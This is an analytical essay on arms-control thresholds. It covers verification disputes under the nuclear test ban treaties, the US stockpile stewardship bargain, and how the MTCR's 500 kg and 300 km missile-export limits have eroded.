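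In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. The Soviet team watched an explosion in Nevada in August, and the Americans went to Semipalatinsk in September. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. American officials said that the test had complied with the treaty, and the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismometers had measured it at 140 kilotons. Both sides had now seen that a reading above the limit does not prove a violation.

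The Soviet test caused less embarrassment because both on-site measurements fitted the yield that seismologists had calculated from a distance with the full geological correction. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites a press report that the American measurement was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Soviet scientists also published the yields of many older tests in 1989, and Sykes found that these agreed with a formula he had worked out without them. He estimates that the largest explosion at the main site for big tests in Kazakhstan was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, before the cap existed.

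The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990 that let each side take measurements at the other's test site when a planned explosion exceeded 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky judged the rules adequate but extremely detailed. He estimated in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban* that applying them would cost a significant fraction of what the tests themselves cost. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it took effect on 11 December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so the new rules were never used on a Soviet explosion.

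Measurement problems explain only part of this delay. Carter left the treaty unratified because he wanted a complete ban, and Reagan opposed further limits on testing. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for finding secret tests and because negotiating over it would slow progress towards a complete ban.

### Looking for any explosion at all

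The 1996 treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. Seismometers record ground movement, underwater microphones cover the oceans, and low-frequency sound detectors cover the atmosphere. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. But a deep, well-sealed test may release too little of either to detect.

Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says the network can detect tests of about 500 tons (half a kiloton) or more. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, adds that at known test sites, seismologists may be able to detect a test of a few tons or less by comparing its signal with recordings of earlier explosions there.

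After detecting a small signal, monitors must still identify its source, and many sources are innocent. Small earthquakes are more common than large ones, and mines set off explosives every day. In the early 1990s, seismologists feared that mining blasts would swamp the monitoring of a complete ban. Judging by the amount of explosive used, several blasts an hour should have looked like hidden nuclear tests of about five kilotons. Khalturin and colleagues report that the number of detectable blasts is about a hundredth of what such estimates implied. Mines usually fire many small charges with short delays between them, which produces a weak signal for the amount of explosive.

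A government can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The pressure spreads over a wide area of wall, so the surrounding rock is not crushed and transmits a much weaker wave. Sykes calculates that a one-kiloton explosion in salt has a magnitude of 4.46 normally but 2.61 if fully muffled. A 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found that the greatest recorded reduction, in a salt dome, was by a factor of 70. According to Liang, the Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, so a muffled 500-ton test might look like one of 12 to 25 tons. They also thought that uncertainty about how well a cavity would work was a serious technical problem for anyone trying to hide a test.

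These difficulties would apply to a low threshold too. The Office of Technology Assessment believed in 1988 that nobody could hide a test above 10 kilotons. For tests between one or two kilotons and 10, monitors would need stations throughout the country being monitored and strict rules against muffling. For smaller tests, the Office found no convincing evidence that monitors could confidently identify muffled explosions. A one-kiloton cap would therefore have been harder to verify than a 150-kiloton cap, and countries could still have disputed whether a test exceeded it.

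The study suggested starting with a cap of 10 kilotons, building a monitoring network designed to detect lower yields, and reducing the cap as the network proved effective. Governments never tried this and instead went from a cap of 150 kilotons to zero.

### Why zero, and what zero means

Some nuclear experiments release so little nuclear energy that seismometers cannot detect them. A hydronuclear experiment, unlike a subcritical one, starts a self-sustaining chain reaction, but designers keep the energy it releases very small, often less than that of the chemical explosives around it.

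The nuclear powers wanted the 1996 treaty to permit some of these experiments. During the talks, the Western States Legal Foundation, a campaign group, wrote that the United States and several others had argued publicly for a threshold that would allow hydronuclear tests. The foundation feared that this would lead to a threshold ban instead of a complete one. The United States had favoured a limit equivalent to four pounds of TNT, while other nuclear powers wanted higher limits, with France seeking up to a few hundred tons.

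President Clinton chose a limit of zero in August 1995. Government science advisers had reported that summer that hydronuclear tests would add little to what the United States knew about its existing warheads. Zero also ended the argument over which country's proposed allowance to adopt, the advantage Schelling saw in "none". A zero limit was no harder to verify than a four-pound limit, because nobody outside a test site could distinguish a four-pound yield from a forty-pound one.

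Some Americans objected that a limit of zero would restrain only honest countries. Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, told the Senate that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero while others tested just below the level that could be detected.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Liang reports that all the negotiating governments understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. But according to CIA reports from the late 1990s, quoted in The National Interest's *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?*, Russian officials regarded hydronuclear experiments as within the treaty's limits. If those reports are accurate, Russia could have carried out experiments that Washington considered violations while believing, or at least claiming, that it was complying.

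### Accusations against Russia

The United States wrongly suspected Russia of conducting a small nuclear test on 16 August 1997. The signal came from an earthquake under the Kara Sea, but activity at Russia's Arctic test site that summer had made the suspicion more plausible. The Federation of American Scientists points out that permitted subcritical experiments use much of the same equipment as nuclear tests, so analysts can't tell the two apart from satellite pictures of the preparations.

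American officials have accused Russia more formally since 2019. The State Department's 2022 report on arms-control compliance says that some Russian activities since 1996 showed "a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard". But an earlier report in the same series, also quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), says the United States did not know how many such experiments, "if any", Russia carried out in 2019. Russia denies breaking its moratorium. The supporting evidence is classified, and the alleged experiments are too small for independent seismologists to check.

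### Accusations against China

The American case against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to avoid detection. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later gave the time of the explosion and put its magnitude at 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

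A magnitude of 2.75 is very low for a nuclear test. Ten known Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so even the weakest moved the ground about 140 times as much. If the 2020 event was an ordinary nuclear explosion, its yield was perhaps tens of tons. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China muffled the explosion.

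Independent evidence has neither confirmed nor disproved the charge:

- Floyd said that the international network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, although Yeaw had described a single explosion. Both were far below 500 tons, and the data could not establish their cause.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal from the area with strong compression waves, as an explosion would produce. But small earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station records them, and NORSAR said that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.
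- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the tunnels at the northern end of China's test site from March 2020 and from three days after the event. They saw no significant change, though the site is large and they had few pictures.

Experts disagree even on how easily China could muffle a test there. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang notes that China's earlier tests took place in granite and other rock, where muffling works less well. The American chemical explosion of September 2026 may help with such questions, because engineers designed it to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

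### Which limit caused the more serious disputes

The 150-kiloton cap seems to have produced more accusations about particular explosions than the complete ban has. About ten Soviet tests looked too large, and for most of a decade American administrations accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap. Under the complete ban, Washington has publicly given dates for only a few suspected tests in thirty years. But the Soviet Union carried out about 278 tests between the start of the cap and its ratification, and analysts could argue about the yield of each one, whereas a ban that stops nearly all testing leaves far fewer tests to dispute.

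Disputes over the cap probably mattered less militarily, even if the accusers' assumptions were right. Both countries had been free to test at high yields until 1976, and American planners assumed that the Soviet Union had collected the data it needed. By the 1980s, designers were also better at predicting a large explosion from a smaller one. American officials did argue that tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would matter, since most Soviet long-range missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons.

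The importance of a secret test under the complete ban depends heavily on its size. The National Academies thought that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help develop improved designs. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues that tests below 500 tons would also let designers study boosting, which uses a small amount of fusion fuel to make a warhead much more powerful. Because China has so few past tests to draw on, it could learn more from a few hidden tests of several hundred tons than the Soviet Union would have learned by exceeding 150 kilotons, though a single hydronuclear experiment would matter far less.

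The US Senate's standard for arms treaties takes this difference in size into account. The Senate asks for "effective verification", a standard the Arms Control Association traces to debates on two treaties with the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It requires that the United States discover a militarily significant violation in time to respond, but not that it find every violation. The 150-kiloton cap met this standard comfortably, although officials claimed otherwise for years. The complete ban meets it for tests of several kilotons. Whether it does for muffled tests of a few hundred tons depends on how militarily useful those tests are.

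The Soviet case became much clearer once each side had measured the other's tests and Moscow had published old yields. A threshold made this easier because the two governments could legally set off nuclear explosions to calibrate their instruments. Under a complete ban, they can use chemical explosions instead. To investigate the alleged Chinese test, inspectors could place seismometers near the site and drill for radioactive debris in the suspected tunnel, but China would have to invite them while the treaty is not in force. Settling the dispute over hydronuclear experiments would require radiation detectors beside the experiments, which governments may refuse because the readings could reveal how their warheads work.

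## What did the United States pay for accepting a comprehensive test ban?

When a government bans an activity completely, the people who lose by it may be able to block the ban unless they get something in return. A threshold lets them keep part of what they had, but a total ban has to compensate them in some other way, which may weaken the ban. For example, generals who give up nuclear tests lose little if they get a better way to design warheads without testing. American presidents made bargains of this kind with their own armed forces and weapons laboratories in 1963 and 1995.

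### The price of the partial ban

In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who that spring had wanted to test in all environments, accepted a treaty that allowed only underground tests. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains why. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and would stay ahead under the treaty, while Soviet designers could use underground tests to catch up in small ones. But they also thought the treaty might widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they decided these gains outweighed the technical losses. They worried most about "euphoria", a mood in which Western countries would stop paying for their defence.

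They asked for four safeguards: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, facilities for promptly resuming atmospheric tests, and better detection of foreign tests. President Kennedy promised all four in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders on 10 September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the letter was instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate.

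The promise of more underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, compensated the military. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*, a secret letter to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Gilpatric explained that the limits on atmospheric tests had created extra work for the underground programme, so the number of tests already planned looked somewhat low. According to a note to the published letter, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wanted to keep the definition of an underground test vague because nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years. Bundy said the success of treaties depended on their "artful interpretation".

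The military benefited considerably from the arrangement. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, told Congress that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets.

Readiness to test in the atmosphere turned out to matter much less. It was expensive to maintain, and underground tests gave designers most of what they wanted. President Ford reduced the commitment to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993. The compensation could therefore shrink once the people who had demanded it no longer needed it.

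### The bargain of the 1990s

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were much less willing to accept a complete ban. In March 1977 they advised the defence secretary that such a ban was not then in the country's interest, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980).

Congress stopped American testing before any president had agreed terms with the military. In August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992), the amendment halted testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests of the safety and reliability of existing weapons over a little more than three years, and banned all tests after September 1996. President Bush, whom The Independent called "reluctant", signed it into law that October. The United States did not carry out any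 of the 15 permitted tests.

Under the law, the prohibition ends if a foreign state tests after September 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then the American halt has been a matter of presidential policy.

In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the country's skill in designing, building and assessing warheads. Clinton still had to settle what a permanent ban would allow. Robert Bell, of his National Security Council staff, explained the decision in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). Every agency agreed that the United States would have no foreseeable need to test once the programme was fully running, in about ten years, but they worried about the years before that. If engineers found a fault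 so serious that they had to redesign an indispensable weapon, they would want to test the new version at least up to the stage at which fusion fuel boosts the explosion, which takes a yield of about 500 tons.

The Pentagon proposed writing an exemption for such tests into the treaty, but Clinton concluded that other countries were very unlikely to accept one. He chose zero yield and, in place of the exemption, promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty in such an emergency. The Independent reported that he had overruled his Pentagon advisers, but Bell denied this and called the recommendation unanimous.

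The trade kept a 500-ton exemption out of the treaty, where every other member could also have used it. It also made the American commitment conditional on the opinion of a few officials. Each year the secretaries of defence and energy, advised by the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces, report whether they can certify the weapons as safe and reliable (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty With Documentation*). If they cannot certify a critical type of weapon without a test, the president will be prepared to withdraw from the treaty, which requires six months' notice.

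The promise to withdraw was the last of six safeguards that Clinton announced in August 1995. The other five closely followed the list of 1963:

| Subject | 1963, partial ban | 1995, complete ban |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Aggressive underground tests | A stewardship programme without tests |
| Laboratories | Modern facilities that attract and keep scientists | The same |
| Readiness | Ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Basic ability to resume the banned tests |
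| Watching other countries | Better detection of tests, more knowledge of Soviet and Chinese work | Research on monitoring, and wider intelligence gathering |
| Leaving | No extra promise; the treaty allowed withdrawal after 90 days | Withdrawal if officials cannot certify a critical weapon |

### How stewardship replaces testing

In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a plutonium core, called the pit, until a chain reaction begins. Fusion fuel boosts that reaction, and the energy released sets off a larger second stage. A full test shows whether the whole sequence works. Under stewardship, scientists study the steps separately and use computers to model the whole sequence.

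Scientists first have to know how the materials change with age. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages its structure, so the laboratories examine old pits and samples for signs that they will behave differently. The results, which are disputed, affect how soon the country needs new pits. In the summer of 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) released a summary of a study of plutonium ageing by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, after first deciding to withhold it. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the agency is hurrying to fix a problem that these scientists say does not exist.

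Two kinds of experiment reproduce the crushing of the pit. In a subcritical experiment, explosives compress real plutonium, but no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. The United States had carried out 34 of these by August 2025, and officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. In the second kind, engineers replace the plutonium with another metal, carry out a full-sized implosion, and photograph the collapse with powerful X-ray machines. The substitute lets them study the shape and speed of the implosion without a nuclear reaction.

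The National Ignition Facility in California is used to study the later, hotter stages. Its lasers heat and compress a small capsule of fusion fuel until it ignites. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026) reports a record shot from April 2025 that released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about four. The capsule released about as much energy as two kilograms, or four and a half pounds, of TNT, slightly more than the four-pound nuclear test that American negotiators had wanted to keep before Clinton chose zero. The United States treats the shots as legal because a capsule of fusion fuel does not produce the kind of chain reaction that zero yield forbids.

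Computer models combine these measurements with the records of more than 1,000 American tests. If a model can reproduce an old test, designers have some reason to trust its predictions about an ageing warhead of the same type. A failure to reproduce the test means the model's physics is wrong somewhere. The newest computer used for this work, El Capitan, performs 1.8 quintillion calculations a second.

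The laboratories also try to avoid changes that would need testing. The W76, a submarine warhead first deployed in 1978, was still the most numerous in the American arsenal when engineers began refurbishing it. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group in charge, said that small differences in the nuclear part of the weapon could have major effects on its performance. Where engineers did not fully understand how their predecessors had made a material, they copied the original process as closely as they could. They went to considerable trouble to resume production of one such material, called Fogbank.

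### What it costs

Congress gave the account that covers stewardship $68.9 billion from 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. Figures for later years come from the NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The table is in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | All nuclear weapons work | Research, technology and engineering only |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2008, yearly average | 5.3 | No comparable figure |
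| 2025 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| 2026 | 20.4 | 3.3 |
| 2027, requested | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| 2031, projected | 29.7 | 4.6 |

A separate law added $3.9 billion, most of which the agency expected to commit in 2026. Congress may not grant the full request for 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that a House committee approved 17 percent less than the agency requested for all its work. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its bill only on 12 November.

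These totals greatly overstate the price of the test ban, because most of the money pays for factories, security, repairs and new warheads, which a country that still tested would need too. The research column comes closer. The 2027 request includes $910 million for simulation, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for the programme that runs the subcritical experiments. But some of this research would go on without a ban, and some of it supports new weapons. The government has also saved the money it would have spent on tests. The ban's price is therefore probably well below $4.6 billion a year, though nobody can calculate it exactly.

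The promise to stay ready to resume testing has received less attention than the others. The United States says it could test within two to three years of a presidential order, but the NNSA has had no separate budget for readiness since 2010 and relies on its other experiments to maintain the necessary skills. Hannah proposed a yearly rehearsal in which crews would prepare a shaft and lower a dummy device into it, because the laboratories were losing much of the knowledge they had gained from real tests.

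### Has it worked?

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since September 1992, and no president has received the finding that would trigger withdrawal. The secretaries of energy and defence gave 13 favourable assessments between 1996 and 2009. In 2002 Congress required the laboratory directors to make yearly assessments, although the Senate had already rejected the treaty. In 2024 the head of the NNSA said that there were "no technical reasons" to test.

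Outside scientists have broadly agreed that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosions, as long as it kept paying for the people and facilities this requires. Committees of the National Academies of Sciences reached this conclusion in 2002 and 2012.

All of this is expert judgement, which nobody can confirm directly without setting off a warhead. The directors who assess the weapons also run the laboratories that receive the money. This does not necessarily make them too optimistic, since a director who wanted tests or a larger budget could express doubt. In the years before 2009, the heads of Los Alamos and Livermore both complained about funding, and the Los Alamos director said that rising costs and tight budgets put the "fundamental premise" of stewardship at risk. The 1995 procedure gives such warnings unusual weight because the country's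 place in the treaty would depend on these officials' confidence in the weapons. Clinton's successors have to satisfy the laboratories every year, not just once before a vote, as Kennedy did with the military.

### "It cannot replace testing"

Opponents of the ban rejected the bargain at once. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued in 1995 that nobody could maintain a reliable stockpile without tests, so Clinton had in effect committed the country to "unilateral nuclear disarmament".

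This argument helped defeat the treaty in the Senate. The treaty's Democratic supporters offered to make the six safeguards binding on all future presidents, which Clinton's announcement could not do. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that the chiefs supported ratification with the safeguards. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said he had no problem with the safeguards, and the Senate added them by unanimous consent. The treaty needed 67 votes, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 to 48, with one senator voting present.

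The compensation had satisfied the military but not the senators. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many of them thought that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. A promise to fund laboratories does little to address cheating abroad or to reassure a senator who wants new weapons and doubts that untested ones are reliable.

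The predicted disarmament has not happened. The United States still has a large arsenal, and the people responsible for it say that it works. The critics have a better case on new designs, because confidence without testing depends on keeping weapons close to versions engineers have already tested, a rule the W76 programme followed closely.

### "It lets weapons design continue"

Critics on the other side think that stewardship works too well. They can point to Clinton's promise in 1997 that the treaty would help prevent the nuclear powers from developing "more advanced and more dangerous weapons", as the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Sends CTB Treaty to Senate* reports. Yet his safeguards committed the country to maintaining laboratories on which "continued progress in nuclear technology" depends, a phrase he took from the Joint Chiefs' 1963 list.

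Bell said in 1995 that the United States was not planning new types of weapon, but by 2026 it was. Williams, who heads the NNSA, told Congress that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. The agency is studying new designs with the Pentagon, including some for destroying deeply buried targets. It wants to demonstrate new systems within two years and have them ready for use two years later. A bill before the Senate would authorise up to two new or modified weapons.

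Defenders of the treaty can answer that it has only ever banned explosions, not warhead design. They can also say that the ban still limits what designers dare to build, because a radically new warhead would rely on models that nobody has checked against a real explosion.

These replies are sound as far as they go, but they mean that the ban restrains American warhead design only where stewardship falls short. If the models become good enough to certify a truly new warhead, the United States will lose little by not testing. If they don't, the agency may build weapons that its laboratories hesitate to certify. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts already fear new designs will lead to demands for tests. Clinton's withdrawal promise covers weapons "critical to our nuclear deterrent", which could include a warhead that did not exist when he made the promise. A safeguard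 limited to the designs in the arsenal in 1995 would have protected the ban better, although the Joint Chiefs might have refused it.

### Did a total limit cost more than a partial one?

Several groups could block a test ban. Senators could vote it down, and they paid close attention to the Joint Chiefs. The laboratory directors had no formal veto, but in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) publicly relied on their assurance that they could manage without tests. Foreign governments also had to agree, because the Geneva talks worked by consensus. Bell confirmed that the United States had offered to share its computer simulations with France, which was then preparing its last series of tests.

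The military's compensation changed as the limit tightened. In 1963 Kennedy promised it aggressive underground testing. When the Senate approved the 150-kiloton cap in 1990, by 98 votes to 0, it still asked for an "effective and continuing" underground programme within the treaty's limits. A complete ban left no tests to offer, so the government had to build a substitute for testing and promise to leave the treaty if the substitute failed. In that sense the concessions grew, but it is harder to say whether they cost more money, since underground testing was expensive too.

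The comprehensive ban clearly faced more political opposition than the partial limits. The Senate approved both partial limits by large majorities but rejected the comprehensive ban, even with the larger package. But three votes over 36 years are thin evidence, and the Senate of 1999 was more hostile to Clinton than the Senate of 1963 had been to Kennedy. The United States has also paid for most of the package anyway, because it needed a way to maintain its weapons once it stopped testing in 1992, whether or not it joined the treaty.

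## Why did the range and payload thresholds for missile exports erode?

Missiles, drones and the countries that sell them have changed so much since the 1980s that governments now disagree about what the export thresholds are for, even though the numbers are still a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. Nuclear testing was different, because a 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974, and designers could learn much the same things from it. A numerical limit is useful only while it still corresponds to the danger it was meant to address, and compute thresholds for AI have the same problem.

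Seven industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. Each applies the shared rules through its own law. MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* divide exports into two categories:

- Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and their main subsystems, such as rocket stages. Members apply a strong presumption of denial and approve exports only "on rare occasions".
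- Category II covers less capable systems, components and materials, many of which have civilian uses. Members decide case by case.

Members also apply a presumption of denial to any missile, whatever its range or payload, if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They refuse, "until further notice", to export factories for Category I systems.

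### Why 500 kg and 300 km

In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, Tom Karako, a missile specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reproduces an account of how American officials chose the range and payload thresholds. A Pentagon working group met in June 1983 to define a nuclear-capable missile. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload new nuclear powers were likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. For the range, the group looked at Korea, the smallest region to which it expected such missiles to spread. Planners there would want to keep their launchers well behind the front line and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

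The range and payload thresholds were a proxy for a missile that could deliver a simple nuclear bomb, and at first they were a good one. In 1987 the Soviet Scud was the only widely exported ballistic missile above the threshold. Missiles were also too inaccurate to be of much use without a very powerful warhead, so a country that developed them probably wanted nuclear weapons. The proxy became less reliable in 1992, when, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), members extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. These weapons can be much lighter than a nuclear bomb. The rule about the buyer's intentions covers such cases, but only if the exporting government knows what the buyer intends.

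Range and payload also depend on each other, because a rocket flies further with a lighter warhead. Suppose a hypothetical missile weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 1,620 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2.3 km per second. Its final speed is v = 2.3 × ln(m₀/m₁), where m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ its mass once the propellant is gone. If we ignore air resistance and the time the engine burns, its maximum range is v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 500 kg warhead, m₀/m₁ is 3,120/1,500, so the missile reaches about 1.68 km per second and flies about 289 km. With a 400 kg warhead, it flies about 319 km.

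The threshold covers any system capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, and MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) has a section on trading payload against range. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* warns that engineers can easily modify many longer-range missiles with smaller payloads to carry 500 kg over 300 km. Members therefore can't rely on the payload and range a seller advertises, and they have urged one another to treat borderline cases cautiously.

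### Missiles built just under the line

Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of one of its ballistic missiles, with a range of 280 km. Russia and India advertised their jointly developed BrahMos cruise missile at 290 km. India joined the regime in 2016 and tested a BrahMos version with a range of about 450 km the following year. Adding 60 kg of propellant to the invented missile above, an increase of less than 4 percent, would raise its range with a 500 kg warhead from 289 to 304 km.

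A designer can also stay under the payload threshold. South Korea built a cruise missile that could fly 1,500 km with a limited payload. In 2020, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, observed that drone buyers increasingly wanted smaller models that Category I does not cover.

These products weaken the rule to different degrees. A ballistic missile that carries 500 kg for 290 km is almost as useful for delivering a nuclear bomb as one that carries the same load for 300 km. A small drone cannot carry such a bomb at all, so its spread does not defeat the purpose of the 500 kg threshold, however much damage it does in a conventional war.

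### Drones used like aircraft

The regime has never covered manned aircraft. A fighter such as the F-16 can carry far more than 500 kg for far more than 300 km, but governments export it under ordinary arms-sales rules. A large drone that meets the same thresholds falls into Category I because nobody is on board. This distinction mattered little until armed forces started using large, reusable drones for surveillance and air strikes, which pilots had previously carried out. Before then, unmanned aircraft were mostly target drones, scouts and cruise missiles.

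Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, made the official American case for change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that many drones meet the 1987 definition but pose nothing like the nuclear threat the regime was meant to reduce. He also argued that, in general, even wise rules deteriorate if they rest on fixed technical parameters. For cyberspace, the State Department was trying to define bad conduct by its effects rather than by the tools used.

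The opposite worry is that a hostile country could convert a drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that experts have warned for at least 25 years that drones could deliver such weapons. It also reports that the research organisation RAND played down the risk of conversion in 2014 and 2018. It is unclear whether any country has tried to acquire drones for these purposes.

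Missiles have also become accurate enough to destroy an airfield or a command post with ordinary explosive, so a government may now want them without any interest in nuclear weapons. Karako argues that missiles have gone from "weapons of ill repute" to "weapons of choice". Reformers think that these new uses have made the missile threshold too strict, whereas the new solvent in the invented case of the lake made the limit too loose.

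### Washington reinterprets the rule

All 35 members must agree before the regime can change its threshold. The United States raised the subject of drones in 2017 and formally proposed in March 2018 to move slower drones to Category II while keeping cruise missiles in Category I. According to Ford, members discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. Many supported it, but some would not agree, and he hinted heavily that Russia was one of them.

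On 24 July 2020 the United States, acting alone, announced that it would no longer apply the presumption of denial to a selected group of drones with a top speed below 800 km/h. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020), the change covered the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk and followed years of lobbying by manufacturers.

Ford defended the decision as a correct reading of the guidelines. He complained that most people had treated the presumption of denial as a prohibition, and compared it to the presumption of innocence, which prosecutors can overcome with evidence. He was right about the wording, which leaves each decision to a government's "sole and sovereign judgement". But prosecutors have to overcome the presumption of innocence for each defendant, while the 2020 policy set aside the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of drones. That is hard to reconcile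 with approving exports only on rare occasions. Officials would still review each sale, but under the looser standard.

President Biden kept this policy and extended it in January 2025. His memorandum told officials to be more flexible about exporting Category I missiles and space rockets, as well as drones, to "certain partners with strong export control systems", which the White House did not name. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) lists American approvals of Tomahawk cruise missiles for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands among the exports that have accompanied the reforms since 2018.

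On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports, whatever the drone's speed. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole) reports that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An unnamed American official cited in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) expected the policy to make the United States the leading drone supplier, instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

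The administration eased its review policy for military drone exports without amending its own control lists, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025). A later president could therefore reverse the change. A Senate bill would make it permanent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to Open New Markets, State Department Says* (2025).

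The latest change concerns space rockets, which the regime treats like ballistic missiles because the technology is nearly the same. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which the White House issued on 20 August, gives the State and Commerce departments until 18 December to update export controls so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, sees this as part of a trend that began in Trump's first term and continued under Biden. But he writes in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that the detailed regulations companies must follow have hardly changed.

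The guidelines still specify 500 kg and 300 km, so comparing successive texts, usually the easiest way to see whether a limit has kept its level and scope, would reveal almost none of this erosion. The requirement for unanimity protected the numbers from amendment, but it also gave the United States a reason to change their effect on its own.

### Other sellers

The presumption of denial restrains a buyer only if the buyer can't get something similar elsewhere. In the 1980s the members and their allies made most of the best missile technology. China has since promised to follow the guidelines but remains outside the regime. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates export Category I drones, though the UAE government denied in 2018 that it produced or exported any. Iran and North Korea, once among the regime's main targets, now supply missiles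 and drones to others, including Russia.

Ford concluded that the rule was handing the drone market to the least responsible sellers. Buyers who turn to those sellers also escape the conditions that come with American weapons, such as limits on resale and checks on how the weapons are used. Stohl replied that the 2020 policy would not win back markets that Chinese and Israeli companies already dominated.

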